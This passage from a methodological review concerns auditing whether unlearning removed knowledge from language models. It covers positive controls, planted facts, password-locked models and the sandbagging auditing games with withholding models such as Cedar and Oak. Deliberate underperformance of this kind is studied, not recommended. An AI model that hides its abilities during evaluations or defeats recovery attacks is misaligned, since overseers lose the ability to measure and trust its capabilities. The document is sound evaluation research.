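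She therefore has to test each candidate, and a general multiple-choice exam is not enough. Fan and colleagues found that an NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 72% on such an exam but 0% on GSM8K, where it had to write out its own solutions. An RMU version scored 76% on the exam and 90% on GSM8K. In one example, a Llama model unlearned with NPO answered a biology question by repeating a meaningless string. Reading a few dozen answers would catch a failure like this.

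The audited model needs the same checks. If it has collapsed, a failed attack says very little about whether the knowledge is gone.

### The models that nobody has opened

Choosing controls from models whose knowledge some attack has already recovered creates a bias. A model that keeps its knowledge but resists every known attack is never included, because nobody can show that it still has the knowledge. The controls are therefore the easier cases, so the measured detection power is too high.

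The problem grows as developers get better at resisting attacks. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of unlearning WMDP cybersecurity questions in Llama-3.1-8B, attacking each unlearned model with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The original model scored 57.6%, and the unlearned models scored between 31.6% and 55.8% after the attack.

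Suppose an auditor counts a recovery when the score passes 41.3%, halfway between guessing and the original model's score. By that threshold, the attack succeeded on six of the eight models (calculated here). If she uses only those six as positive controls, she will measure a detection power of 100%. The correct figure is 75% if the other two models also kept their knowledge, and 100% if unlearning removed it. She can't tell which from the attack results.

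The analysis by Xiao and colleagues offers one reason to suspect that resistant models may still hold something. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and that retraining quickly reverses those changes. Their own method pushes the change into directions with little variance. By their approximation, the share of the change that an attack reverses along a given direction is

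1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*),

where *σ*² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. When the variance is small, the attack needs many more steps, so an attack with a fixed budget might fail simply because it stopped too soon. They also argue that even unlimited training would not reliably rebuild these directions, because the training signals along them average out. That would be good news for a defender, but it still wouldn't show that the facts had left the weights.

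Using a second attack to find the positives can still overstate the detection power of the attack under test. Suppose 100 models all retain their knowledge, 60 with weak suppression and 40 with strong. Attack A, the one under test, recovers knowledge from 90% of the weak cases and 10% of the strong ones. Attack B, which the auditor uses to find positives, does so for 90% and 20%. B finds 62 positives, 54 of them weak cases, and A succeeds on about 49 of the 62 if the two attacks succeed independently within each group. The auditor would estimate A's detection power at 80% and its false-negative rate at 20%, when the true values are 58% and 42%.

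The example depends on the same models being easy for both attacks, which is often true of real attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a range of attacks on 65 models. The success of three attacks that tamper with the model itself tended to correlate with the success of attacks through the prompt. This correlation helps anyone choosing a single attack to stand in for others, but not an auditor using one attack to find controls for another.

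### Evidence that doesn't come from the attack

The six-checkpoint comparison has very few positives if each attack is judged only on those established without it. If recovery means restoring at least half the lost accuracy, and the incoherent models and GradDiff are excluded, fine-tuning and removing the forget-set direction succeed on the same two models, so each detects both of the other's positives. The refusal attack fails on the only one of these where the author could test it properly. IDK-AP doesn't count as a positive because no attack restored more than 19% of its lost accuracy. Unlearning may have removed the rest, or all three attacks may have been wrong for that model.

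It also helps to find the positives with a different kind of attack from the one being tested. Fan and colleagues found that a model's resistance to optimised prompts was more closely related to its resistance to training on the forget set than to its resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Unrelated fine-tuning may therefore be the better way to find controls for a prompt attack, because it is less likely to select only models from which prompts can also recover the knowledge. Unlike training on the forget set, it also adds no knowledge about the subject.

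Another option is to look for the knowledge inside the model without making it answer. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained one simple classifier on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's. Each predicted whether a text came from the forget set, and the training pushed the two to agree. The information they shared is an estimate of what survived unlearning. In a Llama model trained on facts about fictitious authors, this estimate ranged from 0.41 bits after gradient ascent to 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the forget set.

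This measure also correlated with attack success rates across three model families, at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for orthogonalization. Because the correlations are far from perfect, the measure might identify some models whose retained knowledge the attacks miss. But recognising a text from the forget set takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it, and Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning can leave traces of its own. A high value is a reason to consider a model as a control, but it needs support from other evidence.

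All these methods can still miss a model whose knowledge is hidden well enough. The only way to avoid this circularity is to use controls that are known by construction to retain the knowledge. SPUL comes close by accident, since an auditor can remove the 20 tokens and check that the knowledge is intact. She could build better controls the same way, by putting an obstruction in front of a working model and leaving its weights unchanged. The obstruction would be a real obstacle to attacks that only edit or retrain weights, and if they failed to recover the knowledge, that would count as a miss even if no other attack had succeeded.

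Planted facts and locked models also let the auditor control what knowledge a model contains. But she has to choose how to hide that knowledge, and her method may be easier or harder to undo than the one used in the audited model.

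## Do planted facts make good controls?

A planted fact is an invented fact that an auditor trains into a model, such as the birthday of a person who doesn't exist. Because she planted it, she knows how many times the model saw it and when. If she chose it well, the model can't have picked it up elsewhere or worked it out from general knowledge. Invented birthdays are also harmless, so she can share the control model and let others repeat the attack, which would be reckless with a model that still held dangerous knowledge about pathogens.

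An auditor builds this kind of control by training the facts into a model, checking that the model learned them, and obstructing them so that it stops answering questions about them. She then runs the same attack on the control as on the audited model.

### Planting, checking and obstructing

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of 1,200 imaginary people in two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They mixed about 1.4 billion tokens of articles, posts and reviews about these people with 2 billion tokens of questions and answers, and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text.

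The ordinary text helps protect the rest of the model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that when a model is fine-tuned on new invented people, its knowledge of the people it learned about in pretraining collapses within a few hundred steps, before it has learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the pretraining data partly prevented this. A control with that kind of damage would be as hard to interpret as a collapsed model.

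A model doesn't always learn the facts it is trained on. Boglioni and colleagues restricted each group of people to a small share of the weights, and when that share was 1% or 2%, neither model memorised a usable number of details. At 5%, both models did, but not for every person, so the team kept only the people whose details the model gave correctly when asked. An auditor who skips this check will count facts the model never learned as facts the attack missed.

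Obstructing access to the planted facts is the hardest step. Ordinary unlearning may remove the facts, so the auditor needs a form of obstruction that can't change the weights that store them.

### Random Birthdays

Deeb and Roger's retraining test trains an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the others. It recovered most of the pretrained knowledge they tried it on. They then planted facts by fine-tuning the model on Random Birthdays, a dataset of randomly generated names and years of birth, and applied the same three unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answers.

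A recovery rate of 35% means the attack recovered almost nothing. Guessing gives 25% on these questions, and the unlearned model scored under 35% even if the original scored 100% after the attack (calculated here). Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. The best of several dozen rounds of guessing would be about as high, so training on some birthdays evidently taught the model nothing about the others.

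By this measure, the two unlearned models looked much like a model that had never learned the birthdays. Either unlearning had removed the birthdays or the attack had missed them.

The separate model that Deeb and Roger built is a positive control by construction, although they made it to test the attack against a subtler kind of hiding. They froze the upper half of the layers and trained the lower half on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the lower half and applied gradient difference to the upper half alone. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%. The lower layers hadn't changed, so putting the old upper layers back would restore the 98% model.

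The retraining test raised the model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, recovering 48 of the 63 lost points, or 76% (calculated here). The other 15 points may not be a failure of the attack, because accuracy was only 82% on a second set of invented birthdays that the unlearning was meant to spare. The unlearning seems to have damaged the model's recall of birthdays in general, and the attack brought recall of the hidden ones back to about the same level as the rest.

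This success makes the earlier null result more believable. The attack recovered the same kind of fact when it was certainly present, so the null result is unlikely to be due to a faulty scoring program or an attack that doesn't work on birthdays. The control also had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's, so the attack doesn't depend on a model hiding all birthdays.

But the control differs from the models it would have to vouch for:

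- Its unlearning could change only the upper layers, while the birthdays sat in the lower ones. Ordinary gradient difference can change any layer, so it might obstruct a fact right where the model stores it, which could be harder to undo.
- The birthdays to be kept came from the same dataset as the ones to be forgotten. In the ordinary runs, the material to be kept was exam questions.
- It says nothing directly about random incorrect answers, because Deeb and Roger built it with gradient difference only.

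The facts were also hard to hide. Deeb and Roger searched widely for settings and still needed several tries with the best ones, whereas the attack worked without repeated tries. Facts that were only barely hidden may be unusually easy to recover.

This test also uses a single model, and an attack with a detection power of only 30% would pass it three times in ten. A better check would use a few dozen models, with a quarter, half or three-quarters of the layers frozen, and would apply each unlearning method to some of the models.

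Small faults in the planted facts can also change the result. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the retraining test did recover the birthdays after unlearning. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. An auditor using the earlier version would have measured a much higher detection power from what looked like the same experiment.

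### Are late-planted facts easier to erase?

Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, two of their methods removed the birthdays, and the null result was correct. Alternatively, the birthdays may still have been there, and the attack may work differently on facts learned through fine-tuning.

An auditor who wants to use such models as controls needs to know whether they still contain the birthdays. If she counts models that have lost the birthdays as positives, she will record misses that never happened and underestimate detection power. She will overestimate it if she leaves out models that still contain them.

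Some evidence that planted facts are easier to erase than pretrained ones comes from models that handle images as well as text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones, which the models learned by fine-tuning. With identical unlearning settings, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly.

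They also give a theoretical reason. For planted facts, a perfect solution always exists, namely the weights that the model had before planting. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that forgetting must damage other knowledge, by at least

*μγ*²/(2*K*²) − *ε*<sub>0</sub>*γ*/*K*,

where *γ* is how far the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and *μ*, *K* and *ε*<sub>0</sub> are constants from the assumptions. For large amounts of forgetting, this minimum damage grows roughly with the square of the amount.

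None of this shows that the invented facts were removed from the weights. Accuracy may have fallen quickly because the facts were suppressed, and the proof shows that a clean solution exists but not that an unlearning method will find it.

The second reading also has a plausible mechanism, because a relearning attack is a round of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can destroy recently added facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited facts in GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, so that it would say, for example, that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material. It generally lost the edited facts much more often than its pretrained ones, which stayed at about 80% throughout the fine-tuning. The losses were greatest when they trained the layers around the edit. When they trained only the layers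 above the fortieth, far from the edit, the model kept both kinds of fact equally well.

An attack might therefore erase a planted fact that it was supposed to reveal, and the auditor would record a miss that wouldn't have happened with pretrained knowledge. This risk may depend on the attack's training data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained facts into a model one after another and found that how well it kept an earlier fact depended more on the training data for later facts than on the data for that fact. The model kept much more when the later data used varied examples. A relearning attack that trains on hundreds of questions in one format may damage planted facts for the same reason.

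For Random Birthdays, the better explanation is that unlearning erases the facts easily, not that the attack destroys them. The attack recovered birthdays from the frozen-layer and RMU models, where they were also learned through fine-tuning, so it can't generally destroy facts learned that way. The recovery rate also accounts for damage the attack does to intact birthdays. Still, the attack might do more damage to birthdays that unlearning has already weakened.

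The difference between the two kinds of fact also depends on the unlearning method. RMU didn't remove the birthdays. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) reports that basic unlearning methods seemed to do better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods designed to edit single facts did better on pretrained knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), another benchmark for models that handle images, tests the two kinds separately for this reason. Many other benchmarks, including TOFU with its fictitious authors, use only fine-tuned facts, so an attack's failures on them may be weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

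### How often and how deeply the model learned the fact

Part of the difference may come from how often a fact appears in training, rather than when. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with some people's biographies appearing ten times as often as others'. They then applied unlearning to questions about where people worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model was given the start of a biography to continue, it named the employer about 20 percentage points more often for people in the more frequent group. The same pattern appeared in larger models, and for real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public.

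One of their tests also produced good positive controls. Models trained to answer "I don't know" could still complete at least 98% of the biographies correctly. The knowledge was intact, so an auditor could use such models to measure how often question-based attacks miss it.

How the training text presents a fact also affects how hard it is to unlearn. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) trained models on the same facts in different forms, and found that a fact was much harder to unlearn when it shared a chunk of text with facts that the model should keep. To make later unlearning easier, it recommends putting the two kinds of fact in separate chunks and including several paraphrases of each fact. Planted facts written as a list of separate sentences, such as birthdays, are probably too easy to erase, so an auditor who wants them to be as hard to unlearn as real facts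 could embed them in longer passages about other things.

Planting facts through many different documents may also help. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B each false claim by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested "belief depth", which is whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally as it does true statements. Most claims passed most of the tests. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false lowered its agreement only slightly.

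Claims were much more brittle when they contradicted basic science, or when the researchers inserted them by editing particular weights or only stated them in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept claims from the prompt, but those models still gave way to pushback more easily than models trained on documents. An auditor should therefore plant plausible facts that contradict nothing the model already knows, and do so by training it on documents. Slocum and colleagues didn't test how well their claims survive unlearning, though, and a model might defend a claim in debate but lose it after a few steps of gradient difference.

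Their work also shows how planted facts can make an attack look stronger than it is. They trained a probe to tell false planted claims from true statements, and it detected most of the false claims, missing only some of the most plausible ones. They suspect the probe partly relied on a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. An auditor's probe could succeed on planted facts for a similar reason and then fail on pretrained knowledge.

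### Planting facts during pretraining

The most direct way to make planted facts resemble pretrained ones is to plant them during pretraining. This is expensive, but Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did it in *Hubble* and released the models. These have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each standard model has a "perturbed" twin, trained in the same way on the same text with extra material inserted, including invented biographies, passages from books, chats and test questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens.

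This design gives an auditor two kinds of negative control. The standard twin never saw any of the material, and the perturbed model never saw the items assigned to appear 0 times. The design also provides graded amounts of knowledge, so she can look for the detection limit, the smallest amount that an attack finds with a stated probability.

Wei and colleagues' membership inference tests are an example of such a series. The attack here uses only the model's error on each text. The table gives the probability that the attack ranks a biography from the training data above one the model never saw, where 0.5 means guessing. Both models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

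| Times inserted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Even this simple attack is perfect at 256 copies, so a control containing only facts repeated that often wouldn't show the attack's weakness on rarer ones. The same number of copies also leaves different amounts of knowledge in different models. An auditor therefore has to measure what each control learned rather than rely only on the number of copies.

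The timing of the insertions also matters. In six further models with 1 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues inserted the material during only half or a quarter of training. When all of it came in the first quarter, the finished model hadn't memorised it. When it came in the last quarter, the model had memorised more than when the insertions were spread throughout. An auditor who plants facts early and doesn't check the final model may mistake a negative control for a positive one.

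Hubble also includes a case where a weak prompt missed knowledge the models had learned, without any unlearning. Each invented biography ends with a long random identifier. For people whose biographies appeared often in training, the models could produce the identifier when given the rest of the biography, but continued with something generic when given only the name.

Some planted details were guessable. The biographies matched names to nationalities realistically, so even the standard models guessed some nationalities from the name alone. A test set called ELLie had a worse fault. Many of its questions shared a first sentence, and Wei and colleagues assigned some of these questions to appear often and others not at all. The perturbed models then got more than half of the supposedly unseen questions right, while the standard models scored near zero. Like the duplicate birthdays, this shows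 why the auditor has to attack a model that never saw the planted material.

Wei and colleagues then tried to unlearn half of the items that the largest perturbed model had seen 256 times, using RMU and two other methods, RR and SatImp. Ideally, the model would end up like its standard twin on those items and stay unchanged on the other half. None of the methods achieved this at any setting tried, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model towards its twin on the target items, but also damaged its recall of the similar items it was meant to keep.

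These tests measured the unlearned models without an attack, so they don't establish whether the knowledge was gone or measure an attack's detection power. But an auditor could run her attack on the same unlearned models and on the standard twin. Any recovery well above the twin's score would have to come from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

### Knowing which weights hold the fact

Unlike Hubble, LACUNA records which weights were trained on each fact. Boglioni and colleagues divided their imaginary people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the model trained on text about a group, only that group's weights could change.

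They unlearned three of the groups and checked which weights each method had altered. On their scale, 1 means that a method changed the weights that stored the facts more than any others, and 0.5 means that its changes were unrelated to where the facts were stored. On the smaller model's email addresses, the three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.515. A version of gradient difference restricted to the weights that stored the facts scored 0.915.

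The team then attacked the unlearned models by training them on the details of other people and asking for each forgotten detail 200 times. Two of the existing methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, leaked many email addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the version given the right weights leaked the fewest. Some leaks could be lucky guesses, since an email address often resembles its owner's name and the attack made 200 attempts at each one. But guessing should help equally on every model, so it can't explain the large differences.

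Leakage was much lower for every method in the 7-billion-parameter model. Boglioni and colleagues say it's unclear whether this reflects a real property of the larger model or a weakness of their simple attack at that size. With SimNPO, the attack may also have failed because the model was badly damaged, since unlearning cut the larger model's score on a general exam by 25 to 31 points. The other methods hardly changed that score.

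LACUNA's design offers a way to find out. One version limited unlearning to the weights that store the details. An auditor could do the reverse and let unlearning change every weight except those. If the model stopped answering, the details would still be there, and restoring the other weights would bring them back. If the attack failed on the larger model but worked on the smaller one, it would be too weak for the larger model. If it worked on both, the low leakage would be better evidence of removal. But this control would share a weakness with the frozen-layer model, because ordinary unlearning can also change the weights that store the details.

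## What do models trained to withhold an ability reveal about the attacks?

A locked model shows an ability only when its prompt contains a password. Researchers make one by training a capable model to answer well with the password and to imitate a much weaker model without it. An auditor can prove that the ability is there by typing the password. For partly unlearned models, that proof usually had to come from another attack, and for planted facts it came from a record of the training.

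If an attack fails but the password still brings out the full score, the model kept the ability and the attack missed it. If the score is low even with the password, the attack may have destroyed the ability, or may only have stopped the model from responding to the password.

Unlocking an ability with a password proves that the model already had it only if the password gives no help with the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability is not reasonable. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

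Most locks cover a whole ability, such as writing code, rather than single facts. The auditor has no list of items to check, so she measures how much of the gap between the locked score and the with-password score an attack closes. The attacker's examples are also harder to interpret, because one good program may teach a model something about programming in general, whereas the facts in Deeb and Roger's retraining test are independent. A lock may turn a whole ability on or off at once, while unlearning might hide each fact separately. Locks on multiple-choice exams come closest to what a knowledge audit measures, because those exams mostly test facts.

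### One example or several hundred

When Greenblatt and colleagues published their experiments in May 2024, researchers knew of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that ordinary prompting missed. The team used locked models to create such cases and test when fine-tuning would uncover the ability. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and four main tasks, setting aside 30% of each task's problems for the attack and another 20% for the final test.

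| Task | Problems | Weaker model imitated without the password | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Pythia-1B | Often one, at most a few |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Pythia-1B | Often one, at most a few |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Pythia-1B | A few gave most of the gain, but no number reached the with-password level |
| MMLU exam questions | 15,439 | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

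On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice exam needed more because each example contains only a letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. Most unlearning audits also use multiple-choice questions, so one example may not be enough for them. The number needed also depends on the model. Five examples were enough for Łucki and colleagues' RMU model.

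The attack fell short on code critiques because of the answers the attacker used for training. When the team trained the locked model on answers from the strong model it imitates when given the password, its scores came very close to the with-password level. A real auditor wouldn't have those answers, and she couldn't make up for them with more answers from a weaker model. Training on demonstrations from Llama 7B raised scores above Llama's own but often left them far below the with-password level, however many demonstrations the team used.

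An attacker who has no demonstrations but can mark answers right or wrong can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability on code and critiques. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward.

Two further results affect how far an auditor can trust these figures. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, so an attack could work well on these models and still fail on facts that unlearning had hidden one by one. Very small models locked from the start of their training also needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

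### Detection power as a curve

An auditor could use locked models to plot an attack's detection power against the amount of data the attacker has. She would prepare a few dozen of them, define recovery as closing half the performance gap, attack each model with 4, 64 and 512 examples, and count the successes each time. Suppose the attack unlocks 2 of 20 exam-locked models with 4 examples, 9 with 64 and 19 with 512. If she has only 64 examples for the audited model, she should report 45% power, even though the attack reaches 95% with 512 examples.

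The 2024 results show the shape of such curves but not the detection power, because Greenblatt and colleagues plotted average scores over three runs. An average recovery of 60% could mean that every run closed 60% of the gap, or that three in five runs closed all of it and the rest closed none. If a run counts as a detection when it closes at least half the gap, the detection power is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second.

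An attack's results can vary widely between runs. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B while a prompt told it to answer exam questions wrongly. With four demonstrations, it averaged 63.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. With sixteen, it averaged 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The extra demonstrations raised the average by about ten points, but the much smaller variation matters more to an auditor who can run the attack only once.

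### The same locks under different attacks

Locked models also allow a fair comparison of attacks, since the auditor knows that every failure is a miss. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested several attacks on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. Fine-tuning restored between 90% and 103% of the gap. Adding random noise to the weights restored at most 3%. Removing one direction from the activations restored between 6% and 101%. If recovery means restoring at least half the gap, fine-tuning succeeded on all eleven models, random noise on none, and removing a direction on eight (calculated here from each model's average).

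Le and colleagues' own attack, reference-grafting, restored 94% to 101%. It measures the activations when the model is answering properly and sets them to the same value when it isn't. But they took those measurements with the password in the prompt, which an auditor of an unlearned model can't do. In a test on withheld hazardous knowledge, a version that never used the password restored only about 28% of the gap. Only the lower figure is informative about detection power in an audit.

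Some of these locks would also be easy to detect. The gap for the 32-billion-parameter model was 98 percentage points, so it scored at most 2% without the password. That is far below guessing, and a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. An auditor who wants controls that resemble an unlearned model should choose ones with a believable low score.

Le and colleagues then trained one of their locked models further, which made the lock harder to open. No attack they tried, including fine-tuning, restored more than 19% of the gap. With the password, the model still came within four points of the original's accuracy. Without a password to check, the attack results would have looked like good evidence that the ability had been removed.

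The scoring method can make a failed attack on such a model look successful. Le and colleagues tested grafting on another research group's released model with this harder kind of lock. Grafting seemed to close 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and grafting closed only 35% of the gap when they counted only coherent answers.

The harder lock isn't harder for every attack, though. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned released versions of a small Mistral model, which reached 58.4% with the harder lock and 28.2% with the ordinary one. On the ordinary lock, putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 57.8%, about twice the fine-tuning result. Le and colleagues, by contrast, found near-total recovery by fine-tuning, although the two teams used different models and training data. An auditor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning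 will be as powerful as it was in somebody else's paper.

Larger sets of controls now exist. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 withholding models, but these cover only 12 combinations of three base models and four ways of withholding, with five repeats of each combination that involves training. The set is therefore closer to 12 controls than to 48 for judging how well an attack works on unfamiliar models.

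### Attacks that open the lock and damage the ability

A control can't separate strong attacks from weak ones if every attack recovers its knowledge. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a useful control must keep its knowledge and also resist easy recovery. They took a Qwen model that can find security flaws in computer code and made versions that withhold the harder flaws. The table gives the share of hard flaws that each of three of their models reported.

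| Attack | Original model | Password-locked model | Most resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| One solved example in the prompt | 81.0% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Random noise in the weights | 75.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Ten rounds of prompting by another model | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Training on unrelated chat | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Training on a weaker model's answers to similar problems | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

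Training on unrelated chat raised the password-locked model's score to 31.4% and cut the original model's from 71.2% to 32.0%. The two final scores are nearly equal, so the attack removed almost all of the lock's effect but also damaged the underlying ability.

In the last row, the locked model found far more flaws than the original did after the same attack, so the attacked original's score was not an upper limit on the locked model's. The auditor therefore needs the original's scores from both before and after the attack.

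The most resistant model has no password, so the evidence that it kept its knowledge comes from its private reasoning, which named the hard flaws about as often as the original model's did. The attack in the table trained it on unrelated chat for 64 steps. With up to 384 steps, it still reported at most 14% of the hard flaws, but at 512 steps it reported 40%. By 768 steps its output had become incoherent, and it was missing many easy flaws too. Detection power can therefore rise and then fall as an attack gets longer, so an auditor who tries only one length may stop too early or go too far.

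### The auditing games

All these teams knew which models were withholding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors who didn't know could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute ran the games with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and one adviser from Anthropic. One team prepared five models and a second team had to identify the sandbagging ones, first in a trial game and then in a harder final one.

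A withholding model qualified only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. The difference had to be statistically significant on 100 samples, and the password could not contain hints. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from. Taylor and colleagues needed this limit because nobody can reliably verify that a model with a lower score has lost the ability. Anyone choosing negative controls for an unlearning audit has the same problem.

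The final game had two withholding models, both made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of computer-security challenges. The other three models were benign. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models and read their activations, but not train them. They caught Oak, missed Cedar and wrongly flagged all three benign models, so they were right about one of the five models.

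In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They judged two of the five models correctly, catching Cedar and clearing one of the benign models, but this time they missed Oak. In each phase they found one of the two withholding models.

The auditors' best attack worked much better. They fine-tuned a model on a single correct demonstration of the task and kept the version that scored highest, which took Cedar above its with-password scores. They ran out of time before they could try the attack on the security challenges, and they found only one of the two models. A test after the game showed that the attack would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points.

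The same training raised the scores of some benign models, so a gain alone was weak evidence of withholding. One benign model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the moves in the demonstration.

Training on a different task from the one under test helped recover Cedar's ability but not Oak's. Training on a science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points. Oak gained almost nothing from such training, which the auditors mistook for a sign that Oak was benign. An unlearning auditor who trains only on unrelated material could make the same mistake when the suppression is narrow. Training the models to stop refusing requests restored neither model's ability.

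Taylor and colleagues write that "we cannot estimate quantitative detection metrics" with ten models over the two games and one team of auditors. Only four of the ten models were withholding anything, and a detection rate based on four positive controls has a confidence interval that covers most of the range from 0% to 100%.

### Why the auditor shouldn't know which models are controls

Knowing the answer can inflate detection power, as the case of Oak shows. Once the auditors knew that Oak was withholding its ability on the security challenges, it was obvious where to train. Before that, they had to divide their time among five models and several tasks and decide which evidence to believe. In the first phase, probes trained to detect deception gave high readings on Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat successes from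 after the game as weak evidence that the auditors could have won.

So an attack and an audit can have different detection power. If the attack is a fixed program with a fixed threshold, the auditor can run it on models whose status she knows, provided she chose every setting beforehand. If people choose the tasks, adjust the training and judge the results, the auditor has to use the controls to test those people as well.

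In that case, a colleague could hold the passwords and give the auditors the locked models, some negative controls and the audited model under neutral names, without saying how many of each there are. The auditors would spend the same number of hours on each model and record every verdict before learning which model is which. They would then know the answers, so a second estimate would need new models or new auditors.

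## How can an auditor tell recovered knowledge from knowledge the attack put in?

A recovery attack can also succeed on a model that never had the knowledge. Relearning attacks train the model, and optimised prompts contain information, so either can supply an answer that the auditor counts as recovered. Such an attack succeeds on positive controls only because it would succeed on any model. There was a mild example in the auditing games for sandbagging, where training also raised the scores of some benign models.

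The auditor therefore needs the false-positive rate as well as the detection power.

### How much one null result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, combines the two rates in one formula. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the detection power and *q*<sub>0</sub> the false-positive rate, the evidence in one null result is

|log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>))| bits.

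The fraction compares how often the attack fails on models that hold the knowledge with how often it fails on models that lack it. When the attack succeeds more often on models that hold the knowledge than on those that lack it, each bit halves the odds that the audited model retains the knowledge.

Suppose an attack has a power of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It fails on 10% of models that have the knowledge and 90% of models that don't. The ratio of these failure rates is 1/9, so a null result provides 3.17 bits of evidence against retention and lowers an auditor's probability of retention from 50% to 10%. If the false-positive rate were also 0.9, the attack would fail on 10% of both groups. The ratio would be 1, and a null result would leave the auditor's probability at 50%. The power is 0.9 in both cases, so an auditor can't distinguish them using a report that gives only the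 power.

With a false-positive rate of 0.85, one null result provides about 0.58 bits of evidence and five independent ones provide 2.92, less than a single null from the first attack. Kaur counts a repeat as independent if it starts from scratch with a new operator or random seed. That criterion may be too loose when all five runs are on one audited model, because the model's knowledge may be stored in a way that the attack misses every time.

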